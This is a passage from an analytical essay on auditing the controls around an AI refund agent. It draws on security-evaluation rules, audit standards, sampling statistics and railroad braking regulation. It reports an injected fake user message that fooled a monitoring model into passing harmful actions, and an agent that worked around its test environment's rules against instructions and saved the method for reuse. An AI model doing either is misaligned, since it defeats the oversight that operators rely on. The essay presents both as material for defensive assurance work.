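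Visible controls can also deter people. A customer who hears that staff examine large claims may decide not to invent one, even if the staff are careless. An employee who knows that the company logs every refund may not ask the agent to send money to a friend. These effects are plausible but hard to measure, since nobody records the frauds people decided against. Deterring people also doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes.

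The strongest reason to keep a weak control is that someone can improve it. Gujarat's audits were largely corrupt, but the reform reused the certified auditors, the standard reports and a pollution board with the power to punish. About 10 percent of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the experiment, so plant owners had reason to care what an honest auditor would report. If the state had abolished the audits as theater, the researchers would have had to build all of this from scratch. The retailer's approval step likewise gives it a place to show employees better information and a record that helps it trace wrongful refunds. But until the retailer improves the step, it shouldn't say that the step stops false claims.

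### How to tell with the refund agent

An outsider could start by checking what each control has blocked. If the gateway has blocked nothing, it may still work, because the agent may never have requested more than $500. It is more worrying if human approval has blocked nothing. Suppose employees approved all 5,000 large refunds in a year, and customer complaints and bank records later showed that ten were wrongful. If the employees caught 80 percent of wrongful requests, and each catch were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in ten million. A high number of blocks doesn't prove that a control works either, because some of the blocked requests may have come from honest customers. Someone has to read a sample of them to find out how many did.

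The outsider should also ask who tests the control and whether the people being tested know when it will happen. In Gujarat, plants knew the dates of the auditors' visits beforehand and could run their pollution equipment on those days, which is one reason the engineers' visits were unannounced. The retailer should likewise add its false claims to the approval queue without warning, and someone outside the support team should write them, because the team's manager might choose easy ones.

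The retailer can also copy the engineers more directly by investigating a random sample of refunds that employees have already approved. If 5 percent of approved refunds are wrongful, a sample of 60 will contain at least one wrongful refund about 95 percent of the time. To recognize it, the investigators need more than the approval record, such as the warehouse's record of what the customer sent back.

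Another question is what share of refunds the control covers, and where that figure comes from. A figure calculated from the gateway's own log is worthless because the log only includes refunds that went through the gateway, so the figure will always be 100 percent. A manager who answers "about 75 percent by value, according to the payment provider" admits a gap but has clearly looked for one. A manager who says "All our agents are covered" without a list of agents to support it is closer to theater.

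Finally, a failed test should change what the agent may do. *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) lists eight covert-testing audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. Roth had complained in 2015 that the TSA ignored such reports for years. Within 24 hours of receiving preliminary results from the 2015 tests, the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a plan of action. Even then, the TSA could not close the checkpoints while it fixed them.

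The retailer has an easier choice, because it can take permissions away from its agent. It might decide that if employees miss more than 10 of 50 planted claims, the agent may not issue refunds above $100 and staff will handle those claims until the employees pass a new test. It should write this rule down before the first test, because afterwards a manager who depends on the agent will be tempted to argue that the planted claims were unrealistically hard, much as the TSA's administrator did in 2013.

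## What evidence should an auditor accept?

An auditor examining the refund agent will usually receive evidence about one control at a time, such as a test of the gateway or a sample of approval records. The National Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Subsystem Interpretation of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1988) addressed how much this kind of evidence shows about a whole system. It contained the US government's rules for rating security products that customers added to computers they already had.

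### The 1988 rules for add-on products

The rules covered four functions. Access control decides who may use which file, identification establishes who the user is, auditing records what users do, and object reuse protection clears old data from storage before someone else uses it. Evaluators rated each of a product's functions separately. The working group behind the rules included James P. Anderson, whose 1972 report had recommended the reference monitor.

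Every rating fell within division D, the lowest in the Orange Book, so an add-on with excellent features ranked below a complete C1 system with modest ones. A product rated D1 met the class C1 requirements for its function, and one rated D2 met the C2 requirements. Access control and audit products could reach D3 if they had class B3 features, but D3 required no more proof than D2 that the features worked.

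The Center also ruled out adding ratings together. A system built from four rated products had no rating until evaluators examined and rated it as a whole, and the products' own ratings did not count toward the result.

The Center's reason was that security functions depend on one another. The table lists the dependencies in the rules and a rough equivalent at the retailer.

| Function | What it depends on | Equivalent for the refund agent |
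|---|---|---|
| Access control | Reliable identities and, from D2 up, an audit record | The gateway has to know which agent is asking |
| Identification | Protection for passwords and, at D2, an audit record | The agent needs a credential that nobody else can read |
| Audit | Reliable identities and protection for the records | The log needs an account name for each action and storage the agent can't alter |
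| Object reuse | Nothing | The software clears one customer's data before the agent starts the next claim |

Some of these dependencies are circular. Access control relies on identification to establish who the user is, while identification relies on access control to protect the password file. Evaluators tested whether an add-on could exchange information with the functions it needed, but not how well those functions resisted attack. An access control product could therefore pass even if the identity system that supplied its user names was easy to fool.

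The retailer could have the same problem. Suppose one auditor confirms that the gateway applies a limit to each account, and another confirms that the log records the account behind every refund. If the agent and the support team share a login, both findings are true, but the gateway can't limit the agent alone and the log can't show who requested a refund.

The Center still thought add-ons were worth having, and wrote that they could be "very effective" against certain weaknesses where a fully evaluated system was unavailable. An auditor can likewise credit each of an agent's controls for its own function, but make no claim about the whole system until someone has tested the controls together. However, the 1988 evaluators only checked features and looked for obvious ways around them. They did not measure how often a product stopped an attack, which is what an auditor most needs to know about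 a reviewing model.

### Design, operation and level of assurance

Auditors ask whether a control would work if people operated it as described (its design) and whether it actually operated that way (its operating effectiveness). A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers design on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness over a period, usually several months to a year.

The difference matters when the retailer relies on a vendor's report. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, addresses similar reports in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting. Under that standard, a report without tests of the controls provides no evidence that the controls worked effectively. If the gateway's vendor offers only a Type 1 report, the retailer's auditor can learn from it how the gateway should work,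 but not whether it worked that way.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, reading documents and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough. Collecting 40 approval records counts only as reading documents. To perform the control again, an auditor would test the gateway by requesting a $501 refund on a dummy order, and test the employees who approve refunds by giving them a false claim.

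A control can pass a test of "operating effectiveness" without catching important errors, because it only has to operate as designed and be performed by someone with the necessary authority and skill. If the retailer's procedure requires only that an employee click "approve", every click satisfies it. The auditor should catch this problem earlier, when testing whether the control is designed to prevent or detect the errors that matter. If the procedure sets no target for the share of false claims employees should catch, the auditor has no standard for judging whether the control can do this.

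Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor also may not infer from a lack of known errors that a control works. The retailer might have gone a year without a known wrongful refund because its customers were honest, or because nobody looked.

Auditors also do different amounts of work before they report. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, defines two levels of assurance for subjects other than past financial results. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports whether anything suggested that the company's statement was materially wrong. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) explains that a financial audit gives reasonable assurance and a financial review gives limited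 assurance.

These levels describe confidence in a statement, not the strength of a control. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that the retailer's employees catch only 20 percent of false claims. A customer who sees the words "reasonable assurance" and skips the number would wrongly think the employees catch most false claims.

An auditor can reach reasonable assurance on the $500 rule, because they can read the rule, test the credentials and compare the gateway's log with the payment provider's. The statement "only deserving customers receive refunds" has no criteria for deciding who deserves one, so an auditor could not reach the same assurance on it. If an auditor can reach neither reasonable nor limited assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, ISAE 3000 requires them to decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

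Some critics think SOC 2 is the wrong tool for AI. Data Protection Report describes a security vendor that called it insufficient because an agent has no fixed set of behaviors. Data Protection Report says the conclusion may be right but rejects the reason, arguing that most agents should have fixed behaviors. A company can still make its SOC 2 report more useful by describing its control as "stops at least 80 percent of planted false claims" and asking the auditor to test that.

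### Substitutes for a required control

Companies with an agent already in use often cannot meet a rule as written, so they offer the auditor a substitute, called a compensating control. The payment card industry has detailed tests for these. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, allows one only if a legitimate, documented constraint keeps the company from meeting the requirement. The constraint is often an old system that the company cannot update, according to the Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*.

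Suppose a rule requires every agent to have its own account, but the retailer's vendor-built agent can only use the support team's login. The retailer offers its gateway as a substitute. The gateway holds the payment key, labels each refund from the agent and can cut the agent off without locking out staff. The table applies the PCI DSS tests to this case.

| Test | Does the gateway pass? |
|---|---|
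| A real constraint prevents compliance | Yes, if the product cannot use a separate account |
| The substitute matches the intent of the rule and gives a similar level of defense | For refunds, yes; for email and customer records, which the agent still reaches through the shared login, no |
| It goes beyond what other rules already require | Yes, but the retailer can't also count logs that it has to keep anyway |
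| It deals with the added risk of not following the rule | Only if the shared login can no longer issue refunds directly |
| It works now and in the future | Yes, but a gateway added in September does not excuse the months from March to August |

The last test matters for any control added late. Even after fixing the problem, a company has to report the earlier period as a failure. The assessor must also reevaluate the substitute control every year.

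A company that could meet the rule but prefers its own method must use a separate procedure called the customized approach. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* recommends this approach only for companies with strong risk management. Under either procedure, an assessor who helped design a control cannot assess it.

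The PCAOB also requires a compensating control to be precise enough to prevent or detect an error large enough to matter. Suppose the retailer's approvers fail their test, and a manager says she compares each month's total refunds with the previous month's and investigates any rise above 10 percent. If refunds normally come to $400,000 a month, false claims could add $39,000 without prompting an investigation. The next month's comparison would then start from the inflated total. An auditor who considers a loss of $100,000 a year material should give this review no credit, even if the manager performs it faithfully.

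### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an auditor sends a control a series of dangerous actions and it stops all of them. The control might still miss some, and the number of trials limits how high its miss rate could plausibly be. If the miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

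(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Miss rate the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |
| 29,956 | 0.01% or more |

To support a claim that a control misses fewer than one dangerous action in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. One miss raises the number of trials needed to about 4,740, and two misses raise it to about 6,300.

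Only dangerous actions count as trials of a control. If the retailer's employees approved 5,000 refunds in a year and correctly refused all ten wrongful requests they received, they had only ten trials. Ten trials without a miss are weak evidence, because they only rule out a miss rate above about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An auditor can learn more in a few weeks by planting wrongful requests.

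The trials also have to differ from one another. A tester could reach 3,000 by writing 60 false claims and changing the names and amounts to make 50 versions of each. If the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for correlated judges, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 118 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.1 percent to roughly 2.5 percent.

If the retailer adjusts its reviewing model after each failure and reruns the same claims, it will eventually get a clean result, which shows only that the model can handle those claims. The auditor should keep the final test cases secret and report every run. The auditor should also run each case several times, because a reviewing model can judge the same action differently from one run to the next.

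The same arithmetic applies to published results. If Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks on auto mode were independent and representative, they rule out a success rate above about 0.4 percent. But only about 0.1 percent of attacks succeeded without auto mode, so the test was far too small to show a difference.

### Where testing runs out

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained the limits of this method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered software, such as aircraft controls, that engineers wanted to fail less than once in a billion hours. That is more than 100,000 years, so nobody can wait for the evidence. They also doubted that other kinds of evidence, such as a good development process, could make up for the missing evidence.

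Their argument includes a useful result for much more modest claims. Suppose an auditor starts with no opinion about the miss rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is:

(*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1)

After *n* clean trials, the chance that the control will miss something in the next *n* is close to one half for any large *n*. An auditor who has seen 3,000 clean trials should therefore give about even odds that the control will miss something in the next 3,000. This estimate rests on a crude starting assumption, and good evidence about the design would improve the odds. Still, a clean record mainly supports predictions about a period no longer than the record itself.

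The auditor can read the $500 rule, so testing it does not take thousands of trials. The gateway handles $501 and $5,001 the same way, so a few well-chosen cases, such as an amount in another currency or a request with a missing field, can reveal more than a large random sample. A reviewing model has no short rule that the auditor can read, so the auditor depends on sampling.

Attackers also undermine the sampling. The rule of three holds only if future cases resemble the test cases, but an attacker deliberately picks cases unlike those the control can handle. Even if a reviewing model misses only one false claim in 1,000, an attacker who can freely submit 3,000 varied claims has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse its wording.

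*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a research team that used a language model to score how dangerous each of an agent's tool calls was. Any call that scored 3 or more out of 10 was stopped until a person decided whether to allow it. The team then inserted a fake user message into the text the model read. A harmful action that had averaged 8.1 without the fake message averaged 3.7 over 30 runs with it, and in 12 of those runs the action scored below 3 and was not stopped.

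For attacks, an auditor should report how much effort they took instead of a failure rate. A finding such as "Two experienced testers worked for ten days, knew the reviewing model's instructions and found three emails that got false claims paid" gives readers some idea of the difficulty, but it is not a probability, and nobody should put it into a coverage formula.

### The list, the log and the expiry date

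Auditors have long experience with lists of accounts and records of transactions. Agents make both harder to trust, because employees can create agents without telling anyone, and an agent may have write access to its own records.

A company can compare its list of agents with network, billing and credential records. It could also adapt a further check from PCI DSS. Companies under that standard's stricter supplementary rules must search for card numbers stored where they don't belong, and test their search method at least once a year. One way to test it is to place test card numbers on various systems and see whether the search finds them.

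An auditor could do the same with agents by having someone outside the security team set up 20 harmless ones in different ways, for example on a laptop, on a vendor's servers and under an employee's login. If the company's search finds 17, its detection rate is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 64 to 95 percent. The three it missed would probably interest the auditor more than the percentage, because they show which kinds of agent the company can't detect.

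The 1988 rules are still a good guide for logs. They required audit products to run on every relevant action, to resist tampering and to keep unauthorized people from changing the records. They also required a user identity with each event. The agent's own summary of its work meets none of these conditions. The gateway can instead write the log to storage that the agent's account cannot open.

The auditor should test this by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to change or delete an entry. Altered entries are easier to detect if every entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate its hash and every later one to hide the change. An administrator could do that, so the retailer might send the latest hash to its auditor each night. Hashes don't reveal refunds that were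 never logged, so the auditor still has to compare the log with the payment provider's records.

Evidence about an agent can also go out of date quickly. The PCAOB standard's rule for fully automated controls works well here. Once auditors have tested such a control, they may rely on the result in later years without repeating the test if they verify that the control has not changed and keep testing the company's procedures for changing software. They must also consider the data the control uses. The $500 rule can go wrong if someone alters the order database, just as an interest calculation can if someone alters the table of rates.

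The $500 rule suits this approach. A reviewing model that runs on a vendor's servers usually doesn't, because the vendor may update it, though the retailer can ask for a fixed version if the vendor offers one. The approach covers only automated controls, so checks by employees don't qualify.

| What changes | What the auditor should test again | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's language model | The catch rate, since the agent may make different mistakes and word its requests differently | The $500 rule |
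| The reviewing model or its instructions | The catch rate and the share of honest claims it blocks | The $500 rule and gateway coverage |
| The agent's tools, for example a new way to issue store credit | Every route by which money or goods can leave | The catch rate for refunds |
| The agent's permissions or keys | Attempts to go around the gateway or alter the log | The catch rate for refunds |
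| The approvers or their workload | The employees' catch rate | The $500 rule |

Some agents can also change their own later behavior by saving notes or skills. Zabolotnii recounts a case in which an agent found a way around the rules of its test environment, used it despite an instruction not to, and saved it as a skill for later tasks. An auditor who checked only the model version and the permissions would have found no change. The retailer should treat such notes and skills as part of the agent's version.

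If evidence lapsed with every update, a retailer would have to choose between keeping its evidence valid and installing fixes. IBM's customers faced a similar choice with their evaluated mainframes. Automated tests make this easier because the retailer can rerun them overnight, for example by giving planted claims to a reviewing model. Tests of employees take weeks, so the retailer should not have to repeat them when only the software has changed.

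### Runtime assurance contracts

Zabolotnii proposes making evidence expire automatically. A "runtime assurance contract" is a set of rules that software checks before each important action. It specifies what the agent may do alone, who reviews the rest, which components may perform which tasks and what the system must record. It also includes mandatory checks called gates, which return pass, fail or unknown. The agent may act only if every applicable gate returns pass.

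For a refund, the gates might check that the order record is current, that the amount is within the limit and that the log is working. If the log is down, its gate returns "unknown" and the refund waits. When the contract requires human review, a qualified person must also be able to finish it by the deadline. If nobody can, the system must wait or stop rather than approve the refund by default.

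An approval applies only to the exact version of the request the person reviewed. If an employee approves a $90 refund and the agent then changes the amount to $400, the approval lapses. It also lapses if the rules or the component behind the request change before the refund goes out.

Many products combine warning signs into a single score instead. In one vendor's published example, cited by Zabolotnii, three risks have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the system intervenes when the total reaches 0.6. If the retailer gave the 0.45 weight to "no matching order", a refund with only that warning sign would go through. For signals that are either on or off, Zabolotnii proves that a score and a set of gates always make the same decision only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25, so that any single warning stops the action.

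In a test on constructed coding cases, the score with the vendor's example settings allowed 56 of 63 actions that it should have blocked, while the gates allowed none. The gates' result is weak evidence because the same person built the gates and wrote the cases. An OpenAI model then wrote new cases without seeing the gates, and the gates let through 35 of 79 bad actions. Some of the 35 were outside what the detectors were meant to find or resulted from faults in the test setup. Excluding those, the gates missed 16 of 62 (26 percent, with an interval of 17 to 38 percent). A well-tuned score let through the same 35; how a system combines detector results makes no difference when no detector recognizes the problem.

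The version rules had a clearer benefit. The full contract made the expected decision on all 18 scripted sequences, while a variant that accepted old approvals after a change did so on 13. But in a later test on 72 simulated attempts to merge code, an ordinary workflow with the same features did as well as the contract. All these tests used artificial cases, so they do not show that a company would have fewer losses.

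An auditor should therefore treat the contract as a good format for evidence, not as evidence that the gates are right. The contract would show which check allowed each refund and which version of the rules applied. The retailer could get most of this by adding version numbers and an expiry rule to its existing approval system.

### What the certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. To earn a certificate, an organization needs a policy, assigned responsibilities, a process for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits and a way to correct problems. An outside body normally grants the certificate for three years and checks the organization each year.

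The certificate covers how the organization manages AI, not how a particular agent behaves. The retailer could earn one while its approvers caught only 13.6 percent of false claims, as long as it had a working process for identifying and handling such risks. A good process should eventually expose such a low catch rate, so the certificate has some value. But a customer can't use it to estimate how many wrongful refunds will get through.

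AIUC-1 is more specific to agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also works on insurance for agents, introduced it in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Certification includes technical tests of the agent and a review of policies, and the certificate holder must repeat the tests during the year.

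Regularly repeated tests of the product itself are much closer to what the retailer's customers need. An insurer also has a reason to measure risk well, because it pays when an agent causes a loss, but a company that promotes a certificate benefits when more vendors earn one. The certificate also covers the agent only as it was tested. If the retailer buys a certified agent and gives it the support team's login, the vendor's tests do not cover its use with that login. A buyer should ask for the test report and look for the number of trials, the failures and the permissions the agent had.

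### Assessors inside the AI companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, had argued for this in September. Outside testers had often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that serious risks can arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. A model may also recognize a test, which can change how it behaves.

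Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The team's six members have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove certain sensitive details.

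A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with an agreed scope: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

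OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls an essential part of the agreement. That right is valuable because it lets readers tell whether an assessor found no problem in an area or had no access to it.

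Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor whose client restricts the scope of the work must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. An assessor with access to only selected systems could publish important findings, but could not give an audit opinion on the company's controls as a whole. This is no criticism of the assessors, because the pilots are assessments rather than financial audits. But it does mean that METR's work inside the company does not amount to approval of the company's controls.

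These programs give the retailer indirect evidence. They may reveal that the model behind the refund agent tends to deceive users, or that the model developer's monitoring has gaps, but they can't show whether the retailer left an old payment key on a server. The retailer's own auditor needs comparable access to the payment provider's records, the agent's credentials and the people who approve refunds.

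### A model opinion for the refund agent

The following hypothetical opinion assumes that the retailer has given the agent its own account, and that outside fraud investigators planted false claims among the real ones without warning.

| Part of the opinion | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent cannot issue a single refund above $500 without a matching order. For refunds above $100, the reviewing model and the employees together stop most false claims. |
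| Scope | One refund agent, using the software versions and permissions in the attached list, from September 1 to November 30, 2026. |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable assurance for the $500 rule and the measured rates. Limited assurance that no other agent issues refunds: the auditor found none, but the company's search for agents missed 3 of 20 that the auditor had planted. |
| Catch rate | The two reviewers stopped 80 of 100 planted false claims between $100 and $500 (95% interval: 71 to 87%). They also refused 4 of 200 genuine claims. |
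| Coverage | The payment provider recorded 15,000 refunds from the agent's account, worth $600,000, and the gateway's log contains all of them. Refunds above $100 made up 70% of the value. |
| Attack testing | Two testers with ten days and full knowledge of the controls could not exceed the $500 limit. They found three emails that got false claims past both reviewers. |
| Exclusions | False claims of $100 or less; store credit and discount codes; customer data disclosed by email; attackers who can try repeatedly; all refunds before September 1. |
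| Expiry | February 28, 2027. A change to either model, the tools, the permissions or the approval procedure ends the parts that depend on it immediately. |

The residual risk from false claims can be calculated from the catch rate and the coverage. It is 1 − 0.70 × 0.80, or 44 percent, if losses from false claims are proportional to refund value and the controls stop none of the smaller claims. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate, the range is about 39 to 50 percent. The reviewing model probably stops some of the smaller claims too, but the auditor did not test that, so the estimate leaves it out.

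A retailer may not want to publish a figure like 44 percent when a competitor reports only that its controls "operated effectively". But the retailer can use the opinion to decide where to spend money next. Planting 100 false claims below $100 would cost much less than adding another reviewing model, and might show that the residual risk is already lower.

The opinion also makes updates easier to handle. If the vendor replaces the reviewing model in January, the 80 percent figure lapses and the retailer has to repeat that test. But the finding about the $500 rule stands until the end of February unless someone changes the gateway, the order database or the agent's permissions.

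## How should regulators treat agents deployed before the rules?

An auditor can report that the refund agent's controls leave 44 percent of the risk from false claims in place. A regulator must then decide whether the agent may keep running. Applying new rules to every agent at once could force companies to switch off useful systems, while exempting agents already in use could leave the least protected ones running for years.

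The United States faced a similar choice with its railroads. In 2008 Congress ordered many of them to add automatic braking, called positive train control (PTC), to lines that had run without it for decades.

### Automatic braking on existing railroads

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Positive Train Control Systems* (2016) lists the main accidents that PTC must prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone without permission, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. Equipment along the track sends limits on the train's speed and distance to a computer on the locomotive. If the engineer exceeds either limit, the computer slows or stops the train. Most US railroads installed PTC as an overlay, a safety system added to an existing way of operating, so the signals, dispatchers and engineers work as they did before.

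According to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 report *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, accident investigators first asked for a study of automatic train control in 1970. In 2004 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, found that PTC would cost more than its safety benefits were worth. In September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The commuter train's engineer had probably missed a red signal while texting. The PTC mandate became law about a month later, with a deadline at the end of 2015.

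GAO's *Positive Train Control* found that 20 of the 29 railroads it reviewed expected to finish one to five years late. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and gave railroads that met certain conditions two more years. GAO later reported that only four railroads finished by the end of 2018. The last ones finished two days before the final deadline in December 2020, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*.

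People died before railroads finished installing positive train control (PTC). In May 2015 an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles per hour, more than twice the limit, and derailed, killing eight passengers. Investigators concluded that PTC would have prevented the derailment. Two more fatal accidents, in Washington State in 2017 and South Carolina in 2018, happened on track where railroads were still installing the system.

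The deadline also affected what the railroads bought. A more complete system, communications-based train control, would have tracked every train continuously and let railroads run more trains on the same line. The Congressional Research Service found that no US railroad under the mandate was installing it, because of the extra cost and the difficulty of meeting the deadline. Likewise, if a regulator sets a tight deadline for fixing agents, companies could put a gateway around the old agent even when they could have built a better-designed one.

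PTC now governs nearly 59,000 route miles, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2024). *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress*, by Rush and Moscoso (2026) of the railroads' trade association, gives a slightly lower figure of 57,536, or just over 40 percent of the US network. The law targets the riskiest lines, mainly passenger lines and busy freight lines that carry chemicals poisonous to inhale.

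This is sensible, but it gave railroads a way to avoid the rule. The mandate originally covered about 70,000 miles. Railroads could remove a line from it by sending the dangerous chemicals another way, and the FRA accepted a change expected to remove about 10,000 miles. Rerouting may at least have made the original lines safer. A company could avoid a rule for AI agents without reducing the risk at all, by splitting a risky agent into five smaller ones that each fall just under the regulator's threshold.

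### The 80 percent test

Section 236.1015(e) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* sets different tests for two kinds of overlay, depending on how the manufacturer built them. Both must perform the required functions reliably.

A "vital" overlay is built to a listed set of safety assurance principles. The railroad must document that the finished system follows them, and it may submit a shortened risk assessment. A "non-vital" overlay is not built to those principles, so the railroad must show that it reduces the risk of the accidents PTC is meant to prevent by at least 80 percent. Later changes must not make the system less safe.

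The Federal Railroad Administration (2010) said experience with non-vital systems showed that an 80 percent reduction was well within the railroads' ability. It allowed the remaining 20 percent because a cautious engineering analysis predicts more failures from such equipment than railroads usually see. It also warned railroads not to cut corners to use up the allowance.

The 80 percent applies only to accidents that PTC could prevent, on track that has PTC, so a railroad that passes the test has not become 80 percent safer overall. Trespassing and road crossings, which the mandate does not address, accounted for 95 percent of US rail deaths over a ten-year period. The Congressional Research Service expected PTC to prevent fewer than 2 percent of the roughly 2,000 collisions and derailments each year, though those it would prevent tend to be more serious.

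Rail unions objected to the allowance, arguing that manufacturers could eliminate dangerous failures with existing technology, so the FRA should not treat any as an acceptable risk. The FRA replied that no signal or train control system is entirely free of such failures, and that demanding perfection would let preventable accidents continue in the meantime. That is a good argument for accepting an imperfect overlay now, but a weaker one for accepting it forever. The 80 percent test sets no date by which a railroad must replace non-vital equipment, and the FRA only encouraged railroads to leave room for an upgrade.

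### What the test would ask of an agent control

The retailer's $500 rule resembles a vital overlay, because an auditor can read the rule and confirm that the agent cannot bypass it. The retailer's reviewing model resembles a non-vital overlay, and its results would have to show that it works.

The share of risk a control removes, under the coverage formula, is its coverage times its catch rate. That share must be at least 0.8 to pass, so a company needs coverage of at least 0.8 divided by the catch rate.

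| Catch rate | Where the figure comes from | Coverage needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Hypothetical | 81% |
| 89% | Auto mode, on clearly dangerous commands | 90% |
| 83% | Auto mode, on real overeager actions | 96% |
| 80% | The retailer's two reviewers, in the model opinion | 100% |
| 30% | Auto mode, on the actions it reviewed in the tests by Ji and colleagues | Cannot pass |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's human testers | Cannot pass |

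The refund agent would fail because 44 percent of the risk remains, a reduction of only 56 percent. To pass, the retailer would have to extend the review to every refund of $100 or less and catch small false claims as often as large ones.

These coverage figures are adapted from the railroad test, in which the FRA does not count unequipped track against a railroad. If a regulator did the same for agents, a company could count only the actions that reach its gateway. Its coverage would be 100 percent by definition, and a reviewing model with an 89 percent catch rate would pass no matter how many agents bypassed it. The railroad test works because a separate rule decides which lines must have PTC, and a train can't leave the track to avoid it. A regulator of agents would need its own rule for which agents and harms a company must cover, and would have to apply the 80 percent threshold to all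 of that risk.

The rail rule also requires railroads to count every effect of the new system, including any other changes they make to their operations at the same time. Suppose people give an agent more freedom once a control is in place, and dangerous attempts rise by 25 percent. The control can then let through at most 16 percent of attempts (0.2 / 1.25), and the coverage needed at an 89 percent catch rate rises from 90 to 94 percent. If dangerous attempts double, the control fails even with full coverage.

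A test based on relative improvement can also reward bad design. Suppose one company's agent would cause $100,000 of losses a year without added controls, and a control cuts this to $20,000. A competitor gave its agent narrow permissions from the start, so it would cause only $10,000 of losses, and an added control cuts this to $5,000. The test could pass the first company for cutting losses by 80% and fail the competitor for cutting them by 50%, even though the first company's remaining losses are four times as large. A regulator could avoid this by also accepting any agent whose remaining risk is below a fixed limit.

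Finally, PTC mainly guards against mistakes by engineers and dispatchers, who are not looking for weaknesses in it. A regulator could therefore use the test for an agent's own errors but not for attacks.

### When the braking system is off

A safety overlay gives no protection while it is switched off. In 2013 a speeding train derailed in Spain, killing 79 people. The Congressional Research Service reports that investigators found someone had turned off a train control system because it was not working properly.

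US railroads must report such problems every quarter. According to the Federal Register's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), they count the times PTC failed to start, malfunctioned or was cut out, and identify the part responsible. They also count the times it stepped in and probably prevented an accident, and say what they are doing to reduce failures. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) kept the reports quarterly because six months was too long to wait when failures were rising on a particular stretch of track. The FRA's *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025) removed a duplicate twice-yearly report from its regulations, but the statute still requires the quarterly reports.

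In 2023, positive train control failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains. Railroads also voluntarily reported eight larger outages to the Federal Railroad Administration, each affecting several trains. We can't calculate a failure rate from these counts without the number of trips, but they show that a mature safety system still fails regularly.

The rules limit what a train may do without PTC. If the system fails during a trip on track with ordinary signals, a passenger train may generally go no faster than 59 miles per hour and most freight trains no faster than 49. If the fault is in the locomotive's own equipment, the train may go only as far as the next place designated for repairing or exchanging it. A train generally may not leave if its system fails to start.

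In 2024 the FRA proposed relaxing that last rule for outages that affect several trains. The trains could run at the reduced speeds for 24 hours. After that they would have to go slowly enough to stop within half the distance the engineer can see, and never above 20 miles per hour. A railroad that wanted to switch PTC off for planned work would have to show that it had chosen the safest time and the shortest period possible. Railroads strongly supported the proposal. Unions worried that it would let railroads put off repairs, which is why the limits tighten after a day.

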